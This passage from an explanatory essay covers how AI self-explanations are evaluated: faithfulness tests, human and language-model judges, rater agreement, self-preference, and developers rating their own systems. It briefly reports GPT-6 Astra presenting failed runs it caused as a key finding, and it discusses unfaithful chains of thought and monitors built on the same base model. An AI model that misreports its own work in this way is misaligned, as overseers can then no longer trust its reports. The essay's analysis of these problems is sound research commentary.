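The developer knows the most about the system but also has a stake in the score. Users are the best judges of usefulness, but their ratings aren't always sufficient evidence. For example, most of the students who rated SAMI's answers called them clear, but nobody tested what the students had understood.

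The engineer loses most of this advantage with a large language model, because the model has no readable procedure to check. The engineer would have to run experiments instead.

### Why reading can't establish faithfulness

Suppose two banks refuse Maria a loan and give the same reason: "Your savings are too low for a loan of this size." The first bank's model did rely on her savings, but the second bank's model relied on her postcode, so only the first explanation is faithful. A reader who sees only the application, the refusal and the explanation has the same material in both cases, so any verdict on faithfulness they reach from it will be wrong for one of the banks. More lending experience or more readers wouldn't help.

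Reviewers can still catch some bad explanations by reading them. If an explanation cites the applicant's savings but the application form never asked about them, a careful reader would see that the model couldn't have used them. But passing this kind of check shows only that an explanation is plausible.

A chain of thought might seem to be an exception, because the model writes it before the answer and uses it to get there. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can follow the steps and see which ones mattered.

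The researchers had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 school maths problems, and split the models' reasoning into sentences. To test whether a later sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted only the earlier one and had the model write the later sentence again with randomness switched off. A language model rated the similarity of the old and new versions from 0 to 10. The researchers counted 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and ignored the cases in between. They checked 200 sentences by hand and found no mistakes in the ratings.

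Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Every question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to pick the one whose deletion would change the target. As a hint, they saw how the changed target would begin.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model would have continued with "So first, maybe I should find" instead. Another marked sentence looks like the obvious choice because it restated the problem, including the 60 metres, but deleting it made no difference.

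Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. The best scored 48% and the worst 12%. Participants who took longer, had a scientific background or were familiar with AI reasoning did no better. On 25 questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, but it was the right one on only ten (40%). The paper's abstract gives 42%, which isn't possible with 25 questions. The 95% range for the 40% figure is roughly 23% to 59%, so the popular choice may be no better than a guess.

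Participants also did better on questions about DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than on those about Qwen's, answering 38% correctly compared with 21%.

The test is a bit harsh. Deleting the restated problem made no difference because "60 m" was still in the question itself, just as a film review with "awful" deleted may still contain "worst". The sentence that did matter changed what the model wrote next, but it probably didn't affect the model's access to the length of a sprint. Someone who picked the restated problem may have understood the solution quite well. So the study is good evidence that people can't tell which sentences influence the next one, but it didn't test whether they can tell what determined the final answer.

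### Experts on life-cycle assessment

Subject experts are most useful when the subject is difficult. Life-cycle assessment estimates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal, and its practitioners often disagree. Published estimates for bioenergy range from −56 to 163 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule, depending on the assumptions. Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, therefore had 17 practitioners review answers from 11 language models to 22 tasks. They asked for at least five years' experience, which the reviewers reported themselves.

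The reviewers saw the task and the answer, but not the model's name. They first marked whether the answer contained anything inaccurate or misleading, and checked its citations if the task called for them. They then rated scientific accuracy from 1 (poor) to 4 (expert, or better than human), and separately rated how well the answer was explained. The scale has no middle option, so reviewers couldn't choose one when in doubt.

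In 168 reviews, the experts found inaccurate or misleading content 37% of the time. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Explanation | Inaccurate or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 2.75 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.75 | 3.17 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.38 | 2.56 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.25 | 2.13 | 62.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.11 | 2.67 | 55.5% |

Gemma 3 had the lowest accuracy of the 11 models, but the experts thought it explained itself almost as well as Gemini, which had the highest. A single score for overall quality would have hidden this. The averages are rough, though, with standard errors of up to 0.35.

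DeepSeek-R1's explanation score was low partly because the survey ran its chain of thought into its answer, which confused the reviewers. The blinding also had a weakness, because although the survey hid the models' names, a reviewer who knew the models might have recognized DeepSeek-R1 by its pages of visible reasoning.

Donaldson and colleagues couldn't measure how much the experts agreed, because only a few answers got more than one review. They used the standard error of each model's ratings instead. This is a poor substitute because it mixes differences between experts with differences between tasks, and it shrinks as reviews accumulate even if the experts keep disagreeing.

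These reviewers could spot errors that ordinary users couldn't, such as citations to papers that don't exist, which made up as many as 40% of the citations from some models. But they were judging explanations of life-cycle assessment, so their ratings don't show how a model arrived at its answer.

### Ratings of compressed models

Developers often compress a language model by storing its numbers with fewer digits, to run it on cheaper hardware. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) investigated whether compression makes self-explanations worse. They recruited 48 native English speakers, without requiring expertise in AI. Each participant rated 15 explanations from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness and coherence, and at least two participants rated each explanation.

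The explanations came from three sizes of Qwen2.5, each in its original form and three compressed forms. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Some explanations were ordinary prose, and others were edited sentences meant to change the model's answer.

People generally preferred the uncompressed models. The smallest model's prose explanations averaged 3.47 for trustworthiness, compared with about 3.0 for its compressed versions. There were exceptions, such as a compressed version of the middle-sized model that scored 3.51 to the original's 3.41.

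The instructions defined coherence partly as whether an explanation "effectively captures the rationale". The participants had no access to the model's rationale, so they could judge only whether the explanation gave a sensible one, even though the wording suggests faithfulness.

Wang and colleagues also tested faithfulness directly, using planted hints. For the largest model, the share of explanations that passed was 95.6% both before and after one kind of compression, while the average trust rating fell from 3.38 to 2.92. Across all 12 versions, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.15 between trust ratings and the share of explanations that passed. Twelve versions are too few to rule out a real connection, but using the ratings to pick the most faithful version would have worked little better than picking at random.

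### How much do two raters agree?

Ratings are more credible if a second person gives the same ones independently. The simplest measure is the percentage of answers on which two raters agree, but this can be high by luck. If both raters give nearly everything a High, they will agree on nearly everything, whether or not they read the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

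A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

Suppose two raters each mark 65 of VERA's 66 answers High and one Medium, but they choose different answers for the Medium.

| | Second rater: High | Second rater: Medium |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: High | 64 | 1 |
| First rater: Medium | 1 | 0 |

They agree on 64 of 66 answers, or 97%. The chance that both give a High is (65/66)², and the chance that both give a Medium is (1/66)², which add up to 97.02%. Observed agreement is 96.97%, so:

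κ = (0.9697 − 0.9702) / (1 − 0.9702) ≈ −0.02

Kappa is this low, even though the two raters gave the same rating 64 times, because they never agreed on a fault. Finding faults is the main reason to have a second rater. There were so few low ratings that if both raters had given their one Medium to the same answer, kappa would have been 1.

If both raters mark every answer High, their agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 100%. Kappa is then 0/0, which is undefined. VERA's ratings for accuracy and recall would give this result if a second rater had agreed with all of them.

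The same effect appears in less extreme cases. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared two automated methods of scoring the explanations from Young's study of planted hints. For hints that revealed an answer key obtained without permission, the two methods agreed on 82.3% of explanations, with a kappa of 0.35. For hints about what an automatic grader expected, they agreed on slightly fewer, 80.8%, but kappa was higher, at 0.42. Both methods had passed more of the explanations in the first group, so more agreement was expected there by chance.

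When nearly every rating is High, a study should publish the full table of both raters' ratings, because readers can calculate the other agreement figures from it. It should report kappa and percentage agreement together, since either can mislead alone. Reporting agreement separately for each rating also helps. This is twice the number of answers to which both raters gave that rating, divided by the total number of times the two raters used it. In the invented case, it is 128/130 (98%) for High and 0/2 for Medium.

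These figures can't show whether the raters would notice a bad answer. To find out, researchers could slip in some answers with known faults, such as a false statement or a missing step. If both raters also rated those High, their other High ratings would be weak evidence that the answers were good.

### Language models as judges

Human reviewers are slow and expensive. The life-cycle study did not have enough reviewers to cover every answer, whereas in Young's study, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 10,276 explanations for $48.99.

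A researcher typically gives the judge the question, the answer and the explanation, defines the quality to assess, and asks for a number or a yes or no. Ivy's developers used such judges to check its logs. The results can be poor when the questions are about general quality. Wang and colleagues asked three models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, to rate the same explanations that their human participants rated. DeepSeek-R1's average trust ratings for prose explanations ranged from 4.21 to 5.00, while people's ranged from 2.55 to 3.51.

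None of the three judges' ratings correlated significantly with people's for either quality. This is separate from their generosity, because a generous judge could still rank the explanations correctly. The highest correlation for prose explanations was about 0.51. With only 12 averages to compare, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant, so the study can't rule out moderate agreement. For the edited sentences, the correlations were weak or negative.

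DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B agreed closely on the trustworthiness of prose explanations, with a correlation of 0.86. This agreement doesn't prove that their ratings were sound, because two judges can agree by responding to the same superficial features, such as fluency or length.

Judges do better on narrow questions about what a text contains. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a check on a judge that decided whether a chain of thought supported yes or no. On 300 responses, the judge's totals for yes, no and unclear each differed from the human annotators' by at most one. Matching totals don't prove agreement on individual cases (the two raters in the invented example also had identical totals), but they rule out a strong bias toward one answer. For another part of the study, people labelled the responses before the researchers built the automated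 judge, so its verdicts couldn't influence their labels.

*C2-Faith* (2026) tests language models as judges of chains of reasoning, some of which have been deliberately altered. DeepSeek-V3.1 detected 94.7% of the alterations, o4-mini 92.0% and GPT-4.1 82.7%, but DeepSeek-V3.1 also flagged 29.6% of the unaltered chains. After false alarms were subtracted, o4-mini scored highest. It was also the best at finding the exact step that had been altered, though it did so only 68% of the time. Even a judge with a perfect score would only be detecting flaws in the written argument, and the model that wrote it may have reached its answer in some other way.

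Planted-hint studies avoid this difficulty because the experiment has already shown that the hint changed the answer. The judge only has to decide whether the explanation acknowledges this. But the choice of judge can still change which models look most faithful. Young compared three methods: Claude Sonnet 4 and the phrase search with a panel, both from his original study, and the phrase search alone. The table shows the share of explanations that each method counted as acknowledging the hint.

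| Model | Phrase search | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The search and panel rank Qwen3.5-27B as the most faithful of the 12 models, but Claude ranks it seventh. OLMo-3.1-32B is ninth according to the search and panel and third according to Claude. More data wouldn't resolve these disagreements, because the methods define an admission differently. For hints about a professor's opinion, the search and panel passed 883 explanations that Claude failed, while Claude passed only 2 that the search and panel failed.

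Young used Claude's verdicts as the main result of the original study, but he doesn't argue that any of the three methods is the correct one. He recommends that researchers publish the judge's full prompt and report the range of results from several methods. A sample of human verdicts would also help, as long as the people and the judge use the same definition.

### Do models favour their own work?

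A language model used as a judge may also rate its own output higher than it deserves, which researchers call self-preference. This is hard to measure because a model that rates its own answer higher may have written the better one, so someone else first has to establish which answer is better.

Epoch AI, a research group, has such a standard for its own employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) uses it to grade six models on tasks from Epoch's daily work. None met the standard, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Researchers can check a model's assessment of its own work against grades like these. In an earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced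 no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Choosing a more capable judge may not reduce self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability doesn't reduce this bias and can make it worse.

The bias isn't always large. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) trained models to have different characters and had them score stories. The judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. But a judge's character did affect the scores it gave to identical stories, so the choice of judge still mattered.

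The obvious precaution is to use a judge from a different model family. But that judge may be less accurate if a model has more information about itself than other models do, as Li and colleagues concluded. Garg points out that the best monitor for a model might then be one built on the same base model, which could miss the same errors.

### A model that checks its own explanations

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, went further and had each model help to score its own explanations. They wanted to know whether adding explanations to the worked examples in a prompt improves a model's answers, and whether faithful explanations help more. One of their two measures of faithfulness averages three checks:

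1. The model writes at least five questions based on its explanation, then decides whether the explanation contains enough information to answer each one.
2. The model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer. The explanation passes if the model changes its answer after reading the new version.
3. The model picks the five most important words. The researchers remove them and see whether the model recognises that it no longer has enough information.

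The earlier version of this measure used a separate, larger model to write the questions and the altered explanations. Dhaini and colleagues instead use the model that produced the original explanation, and run every check in a separate session. They say this saves a lot of money, because each explanation needs many extra model calls, and keeps the questions and altered explanations close to the model's own style and its way of representing the task.

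The separate sessions prevent the model from looking back at what it wrote, but it has the same weaknesses in both. One of the study's six sets of questions tests sarcasm, and a model that misunderstands sarcasm may misread a sentence when it explains its answer and again when it checks the explanation. The argument about style can also count against having a model check its own explanations, since it may find its own vague wording clear.

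An outside judge would reduce this problem but wouldn't solve the deeper one, which is that an inaccurate explanation could pass both checks. Suppose a model writes that the bank refused Maria because her middle initial is Q. It then writes the question "Which part of Maria's name led to the refusal?" and correctly marks the explanation as answering it. The explanation passes the first check, although the reason is invented. The second check tests whether the model follows an explanation it is given, but the model might follow any explanation, including one unrelated to how it reached its original answer.

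In this study, the model sometimes had to explain answers it hadn't chosen. The worked examples were questions it had got wrong, and the researchers had it write new explanations for the correct answers. That makes sense for teaching a model by example, but those explanations can hardly be faithful to how the model chose its own answers.

The second measure also has the model edit its explanation, then tests whether its answer follows the edit. The two measures are similar but gave different results for roughly half the explanations, partly because of how they are scored. The first counts only about the top quarter of explanations in each set as faithful, so if the second counted three-quarters as faithful, their results would have to differ for at least half. Choosing the highest-scoring explanations on either measure, rather than random ones, improved the models' accuracy by only about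 one percentage point on average.

Dhaini and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure directly reveals a model's hidden reasoning, and they advise against treating any single measure as the truth. They rejected the usual kind of language-model judge for this purpose because it mainly assesses the surface quality of an explanation.

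## Why might developers rate their own system's explanations too highly?

The developers of SAMI and VERA prepared the test questions and marked the answers themselves, with one person doing most of this for VERA. When developers evaluate their own system, the scores can be too high even if everyone is honest. Evaluators have to decide which questions are fair, what an ambiguous sentence means and how serious an omission is, and those who have spent months building the system will probably judge it leniently in doubtful cases.

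### From choosing the questions to marking the answers

Sushri and colleagues report that SAMI's developers used only the published questions that seemed relevant to SAMI. They had to filter the questions, but a developer can easily start treating "relevant" as "covered by the self-model". In the classroom trial, a student asked SAMI, "How do you compare to other educational AI tools?" Basappa and colleagues listed this question as unrelated to SAMI, along with one about the tastiest sandwich. It is clearly about SAMI, but the self-model presumably contains nothing about other tools.

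Rewording can also make a question easier for the system to answer. One of VERA's test questions asks whether running a simulation uses "behavior processes such as consuming, producing". A student would be more likely to ask whether it matters what the rabbits eat. The developer's version sounds like VERA's documentation, so the similarity search is more likely to find the right passage.

A developer may also fill gaps in an answer without noticing them. VERA's answer about how to use its output recommends "running simulations with different initial conditions or changing parameters". This seems complete to the developer, who knows which parameters VERA has and where to change them, but a biology student may have no idea where to start. VERA's prompt even included an instruction to make answers simple enough for "any AI researcher", and the developer also rated them from an AI researcher's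 perspective. Sushri and colleagues warned about this kind of bias from familiarity.

The raters also knew which system had written each answer, because there was only one. Blinding them would have required mixing in answers from another source. Basappa and colleagues had already asked SAMI the same 66 questions with its self-model removed, so they could have shuffled the two sets of answers together and rated them without labels.

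Developers can also raise a score by running the test questions, fixing whatever goes wrong and running them again. The fixes may be real improvements, but the new score no longer shows how the system handles unfamiliar questions. Neither study mentions keeping some questions back for a final test, though neither gives any sign that the developers tuned their prompts on the 66 questions. VERA's team knew the questions in advance, because three of its five authors had worked on the SAMI study and the other two had commented on drafts of it.

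Jin and colleagues give a clearer example from Ivy, the same laboratory's course coach. To help Ivy respond to mistakes, they wrote a record for each of nine quiz questions, describing the misunderstandings behind the wrong answers. They then tested Ivy on the same nine questions, and it found a matching record for 100% of the answers. This shows that the lookup works, but not how Ivy would handle a new question. They apparently submitted all 38 answer options, only 22 of which were wrong, so Ivy must have assigned a type of error to correct answers too.

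Loose criteria, such as VERA's "mostly correct", let a well-disposed rater be generous. A second scientist partly reviewed VERA's ratings, but this was a weaker check than rating the answers from scratch, because a reviewer who sees a rating of High with a justification may accept it unless something is obviously wrong. At one point, Sushri and colleagues call the exercise a "user evaluation", although the developer did the rating and no students took part.

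SAMI's developers had similar incentives but were much stricter, so knowing that developers rated their own system doesn't reveal how generous they were.

### Ivy's blind vote

Dass and colleagues took more precautions when they tested Ivy in 2025. They compared it with a baseline that used the same language model but searched the course's video transcripts instead of TMK models. Seven members of the Ivy team read both systems' answers to 30 questions without knowing which was which. They could vote for one answer, both or neither.

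| Type of question | Votes for Ivy | Votes for the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Task (the goal of a skill) | 21 | 12 |
| Method (the steps) | 22 | 15 |
| Knowledge (terms and definitions) | 19 | 19 |
| Student (what a learner might ask) | 20 | 16 |
| Off-topic | 33 | 13 |
| Total | 115 | 75 |

Half of Ivy's 40-vote lead comes from the off-topic questions, such as "Who is your favorite superhero?" These test how well a system handles irrelevant questions, not whether it can explain a skill. Without them, Ivy leads 82 to 62.

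Seven people voting on 30 questions should produce 210 evaluations, but Dass and colleagues report 140. Their appendix breaks down the votes by type of question and by skill, but doesn't explain the difference. The team may have divided up the questions, but not evenly. There were six questions of each type, so an even split would give 28 evaluations per type, and Ivy got 33 votes on the off-topic questions alone. Those questions, on which Ivy did best, therefore made up at least 33 of the 140 evaluations, or about 24%, instead of 20%.

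Developers may have recognized their own system's answers even though the systems' names were hidden. For a question about the goal of a painting task, Ivy's answer was in logical notation, "Painted(Ladder) & Painted(Ceiling)", while the baseline's was in plain English. Anyone who had worked on Ivy's TMK models could probably guess which answer was Ivy's.

Blinding also doesn't remove bias from the choice of questions. The team wrote questions to cover every component of the TMK models, which Ivy uses to answer. They also defined correctness as factual accuracy "based on TMK", so the baseline could lose a vote for a true answer that followed the lectures but not the model. The evaluators rated correctness and four other qualities separately, but Dass and colleagues published only the overall votes. Readers can't tell whether Ivy won because it was more accurate or because the evaluators preferred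 its style.

### Writing the key and marking the answers

*Improving Procedural Skill Explanations via Constrained Generation* (Dass, Bowlin and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Ivy with two versions of GPT on 20 questions about four skills. For each skill, only the person who had built its TMK model judged whether the answers were correct. These builders rated 13 of the 20 answers from each version of Ivy fully correct, compared with seven from GPT with access to the course transcripts and three from GPT alone. Three out of 20 seems low for standard AI topics, so the builders may have been looking for the course's own version of each skill.

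Because nobody else judged correctness, the researchers couldn't measure agreement on it, which they list as a limitation. They don't mention blinding the builders. Blinding would have been difficult because the newer version of Ivy can produce answers such as "Begin in RG_S0 (EmbarkGuard)", where RG_S0 is a label from the TMK model.

The builder and six colleagues also rated each answer for three kinds of structure: causes (what must be true before a step can happen), purposes (how a step serves the goal) and decomposition (how the task breaks down into smaller ones). The study calls the colleagues "independent annotators" and uses their ratings to represent a novice's view. But all six were developers on the Ivy team who knew how TMK models work. They were independent only in that they hadn't built the model for that skill.

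Each builder had also marked which structures a good answer to each question should contain. For the newer version of Ivy, the builders' ratings matched these expectations with an F1 of 0.90 to 0.92, while their colleagues' ratings had an F1 of 0.75 to 0.84. This gap does not show that the builders inflated their ratings, because both groups were compared with the builders' own expectations. A colleague could get a lower F1 by being either stricter or more generous than the builder.

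The published figures are enough to work out which happened. For causes, the builders' ratings matched their expectations on 18 of the 20 answers, and they found causes everywhere they expected them. With an F1 of 0.909, they must have expected causes in ten answers and found them in 12. The same calculation works for the six colleagues, who made 120 judgements of each kind of structure.

| Structure | Builders found it in | Colleagues found it in | Builders' F1 | Colleagues' F1 |
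|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 12 of 20 (60%) | 76 of 120 (63%) | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Purposes | 12 of 20 (60%) | 87 of 120 (73%) | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Decomposition | 10 of 20 (50%) | 65 of 120 (54%) | 0.90 | 0.75 |

(The counts for purposes and decomposition assume that the builders expected them in 12 and ten answers respectively, which fits the average ratings in the study.)

The colleagues found every kind of structure slightly more often than the builders did, so generous ratings by the builders can't explain the gap in F1. In 24 of the 32 disagreements about causes, a colleague found causes that the builder hadn't expected. For GPT alone, the gap reverses on decomposition, where the colleagues' F1 was 0.57 and the builders' was 0.53.

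The ratings for correctness could still be biased, and there are no other ratings to compare them with. Bias is also possible in the laboratory's more recent work. Jin and colleagues say that "expert evaluators" rated Ivy's new feedback, but they don't say who the evaluators were, how many took part or whether they knew which version of Ivy had written it.

### Evidence from schools and hospitals

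In education research, evaluations that a programme's developer ran or paid for have reported larger effects, on average, than independent evaluations of the same programme. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Average effect sizes in developer-commissioned and independent evaluations*, using studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government archive of research on education programmes. The average effect was 1.7 times as large in the developers' evaluations, according to their summary, *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*.

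Something about the developers' studies must have differed, because their programmes weren't simply better. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers are more likely to bury disappointing results. The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, which covers a 2019 draft of the study, gives other explanations. One reading study left out struggling students who hadn't finished the programme but kept similar students in the comparison group. Developers also often write their own tests. In a later analysis, Wolf found larger effects on tests written by people who might have a stake in the programme than on independent tests, and concluded that the two kinds of test overlap only slightly in what they measure.

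Writing the test is the closest parallel to the SAMI and VERA studies, because the developers of those systems also chose the questions. But the figure of 1.7 doesn't apply to them. It compares students' gains with those of a comparison group, while the SAMI and VERA studies reported percentages of good answers and had no comparison group, so dividing VERA's 100% by 1.7 wouldn't give an estimate of its real score.

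In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues reviewed trials in which two groups of assessors judged the same outcome, such as whether a patient had improved. One group knew which treatment each patient had received, and the other was blinded. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio, a measure of the treatment's effect, by 36%. Yet in a typical trial, the two groups agreed on 78% of assessments, and the exaggeration came from misclassifying only about 3% of patients.

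A hypothetical trial shows how so few errors can have a large effect. Suppose 100 patients take a new drug, 100 take a placebo, and 20 in each group fail to recover. The drug has no effect, so the odds ratio is 1. Now suppose an assessor who knows which patients took the drug counts six of the 20 failures in that group as recoveries. This misclassifies only 3% of all the patients, but the odds of failing to recover are now 14/86 with the drug and 20/80 without it. The odds ratio falls to 0.65, so the drug appears to cut the odds of failing to recover by about a third.

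Comparisons such as the one between Ivy and its baseline are vulnerable in the same way, because a few lenient judgements of one system can put it ahead. A simple percentage is less sensitive. If SAMI's developers had wrongly passed two of its 66 answers, its score would be only 3 percentage points too high.

A newer review by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues, *Observer bias in RCTs*, covers 66 trials and puts the average exaggeration at 29%. The size of the exaggeration depends on how much judgement is involved. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports almost no effect of unblinded assessors in studies that combined objective and subjective outcomes, but clear exaggeration for subjective ones. Anyone can check the code to see whether SAMI uses location, so that question is fairly objective. Judging whether an answer captures "most relevant information",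 as VERA's rating scale requires, is much more subjective.

Outsiders have also tested a medical AI system against its developer's claims. Epic, an American hospital software company, developed a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The usual score for such a model is the area under the curve, which is the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Epic's fact sheet reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a University of Michigan study of 38,455 hospital stays, reported a score of 0.63.

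A developer can honestly report a score that means little if the labels used to calculate it are poor. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

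Epic later released a second version and reported scores of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems and found scores of 0.82 to 0.92, which broadly supports Epic's figures. But when hospitals set the model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, which Epic's headline score doesn't show. In the same study, the original version scored from 0.65 to 0.84 depending on the health system, so a single outside test can also mislead.

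### What developers can see that outsiders can't

Developers are often best able to catch factual errors. An outsider without access to the code would probably have accepted SAMI's false but plausible claim about the five specialisations, and could easily have given SAMI a higher score than its developers did.

Internal tests are also cheap and quick, since one person can rate 66 short answers in about a day without recruiting participants or exposing students to a faulty system. SAMI's developers used their test to find a likely gap in its self-model, which is useful to know whether the true score was 74% or 65%. Basappa and colleagues seem about right to call evaluation by developers necessary but not sufficient.

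An early internal test becomes a problem when it is the only test. This may be common, since only one in five of the papers that Nauta and colleagues surveyed tested a new explanation method with users. Even those user studies may not have been independent, since the methods' inventors probably ran most of them.

No one appears to have published an independent re-rating of VERA's answers, so the size of any bias in its near-perfect ratings is unknown and could be zero. Sushri and colleagues printed only one of the 66 answers in full, so outsiders can't rate the others from the paper.

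### What each remedy removes

No single precaution deals with every source of bias, and some work only in combination.

| Remedy | What it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collect questions from users, and keep some back until the system is finished | Conveniently worded questions, and tuning on the test | Generous marking |
| Write the reference list before reading the answers | Filling gaps from memory, and standards that shift to suit an answer | Errors and omissions in the list |
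| Mix in another system's answers without labels | Favouring answers because of where they came from | Raters may recognise a system's style |
| Have two people rate every answer separately | One person's slips and quirks | Both may share the same bias |
| Use raters from outside the team | A personal stake in the score | Raters may miss errors about the design |
| Register the questions, criteria and measures in advance | Reporting only the flattering results | The questions or criteria may be poor from the start |

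Outside raters can still use the developers' knowledge. The developers could write the reference list from the code, and the outsiders could mark the answers against it. If an answer contained a statement that wasn't on the list, someone could check it by running the program instead of asking the developers whether it was close enough.

For systems with a recognisable style, such as Ivy, a language model could rewrite both systems' answers in the same plain English before anyone votes. Somebody would have to check that the model hadn't added, removed or corrected anything. Rewriting would also make the comparison useless for judging clarity, so the team would need to test clarity separately, with students.

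Wolf and colleagues recommend registering evaluations in advance. The Hechinger Report notes that this can be awkward in schools, where researchers often have to adjust an experiment partway through. A test of 66 questions on a computer has few such complications, so the developers could publish the questions and the rating scale before running it, and explain any later changes.

VERA's developer could start by publishing all 66 answers, along with the self-model and the reason for each rating. Two outsiders with access to the code could then rate the answers separately, with some deliberately faulty ones mixed in. If they caught the faulty answers and rated nearly all the others High, the original ratings would be much more credible. If they disagreed with the developer's ratings, the written reasons would help show whether the disagreement was about the facts or about how strictly to rate.
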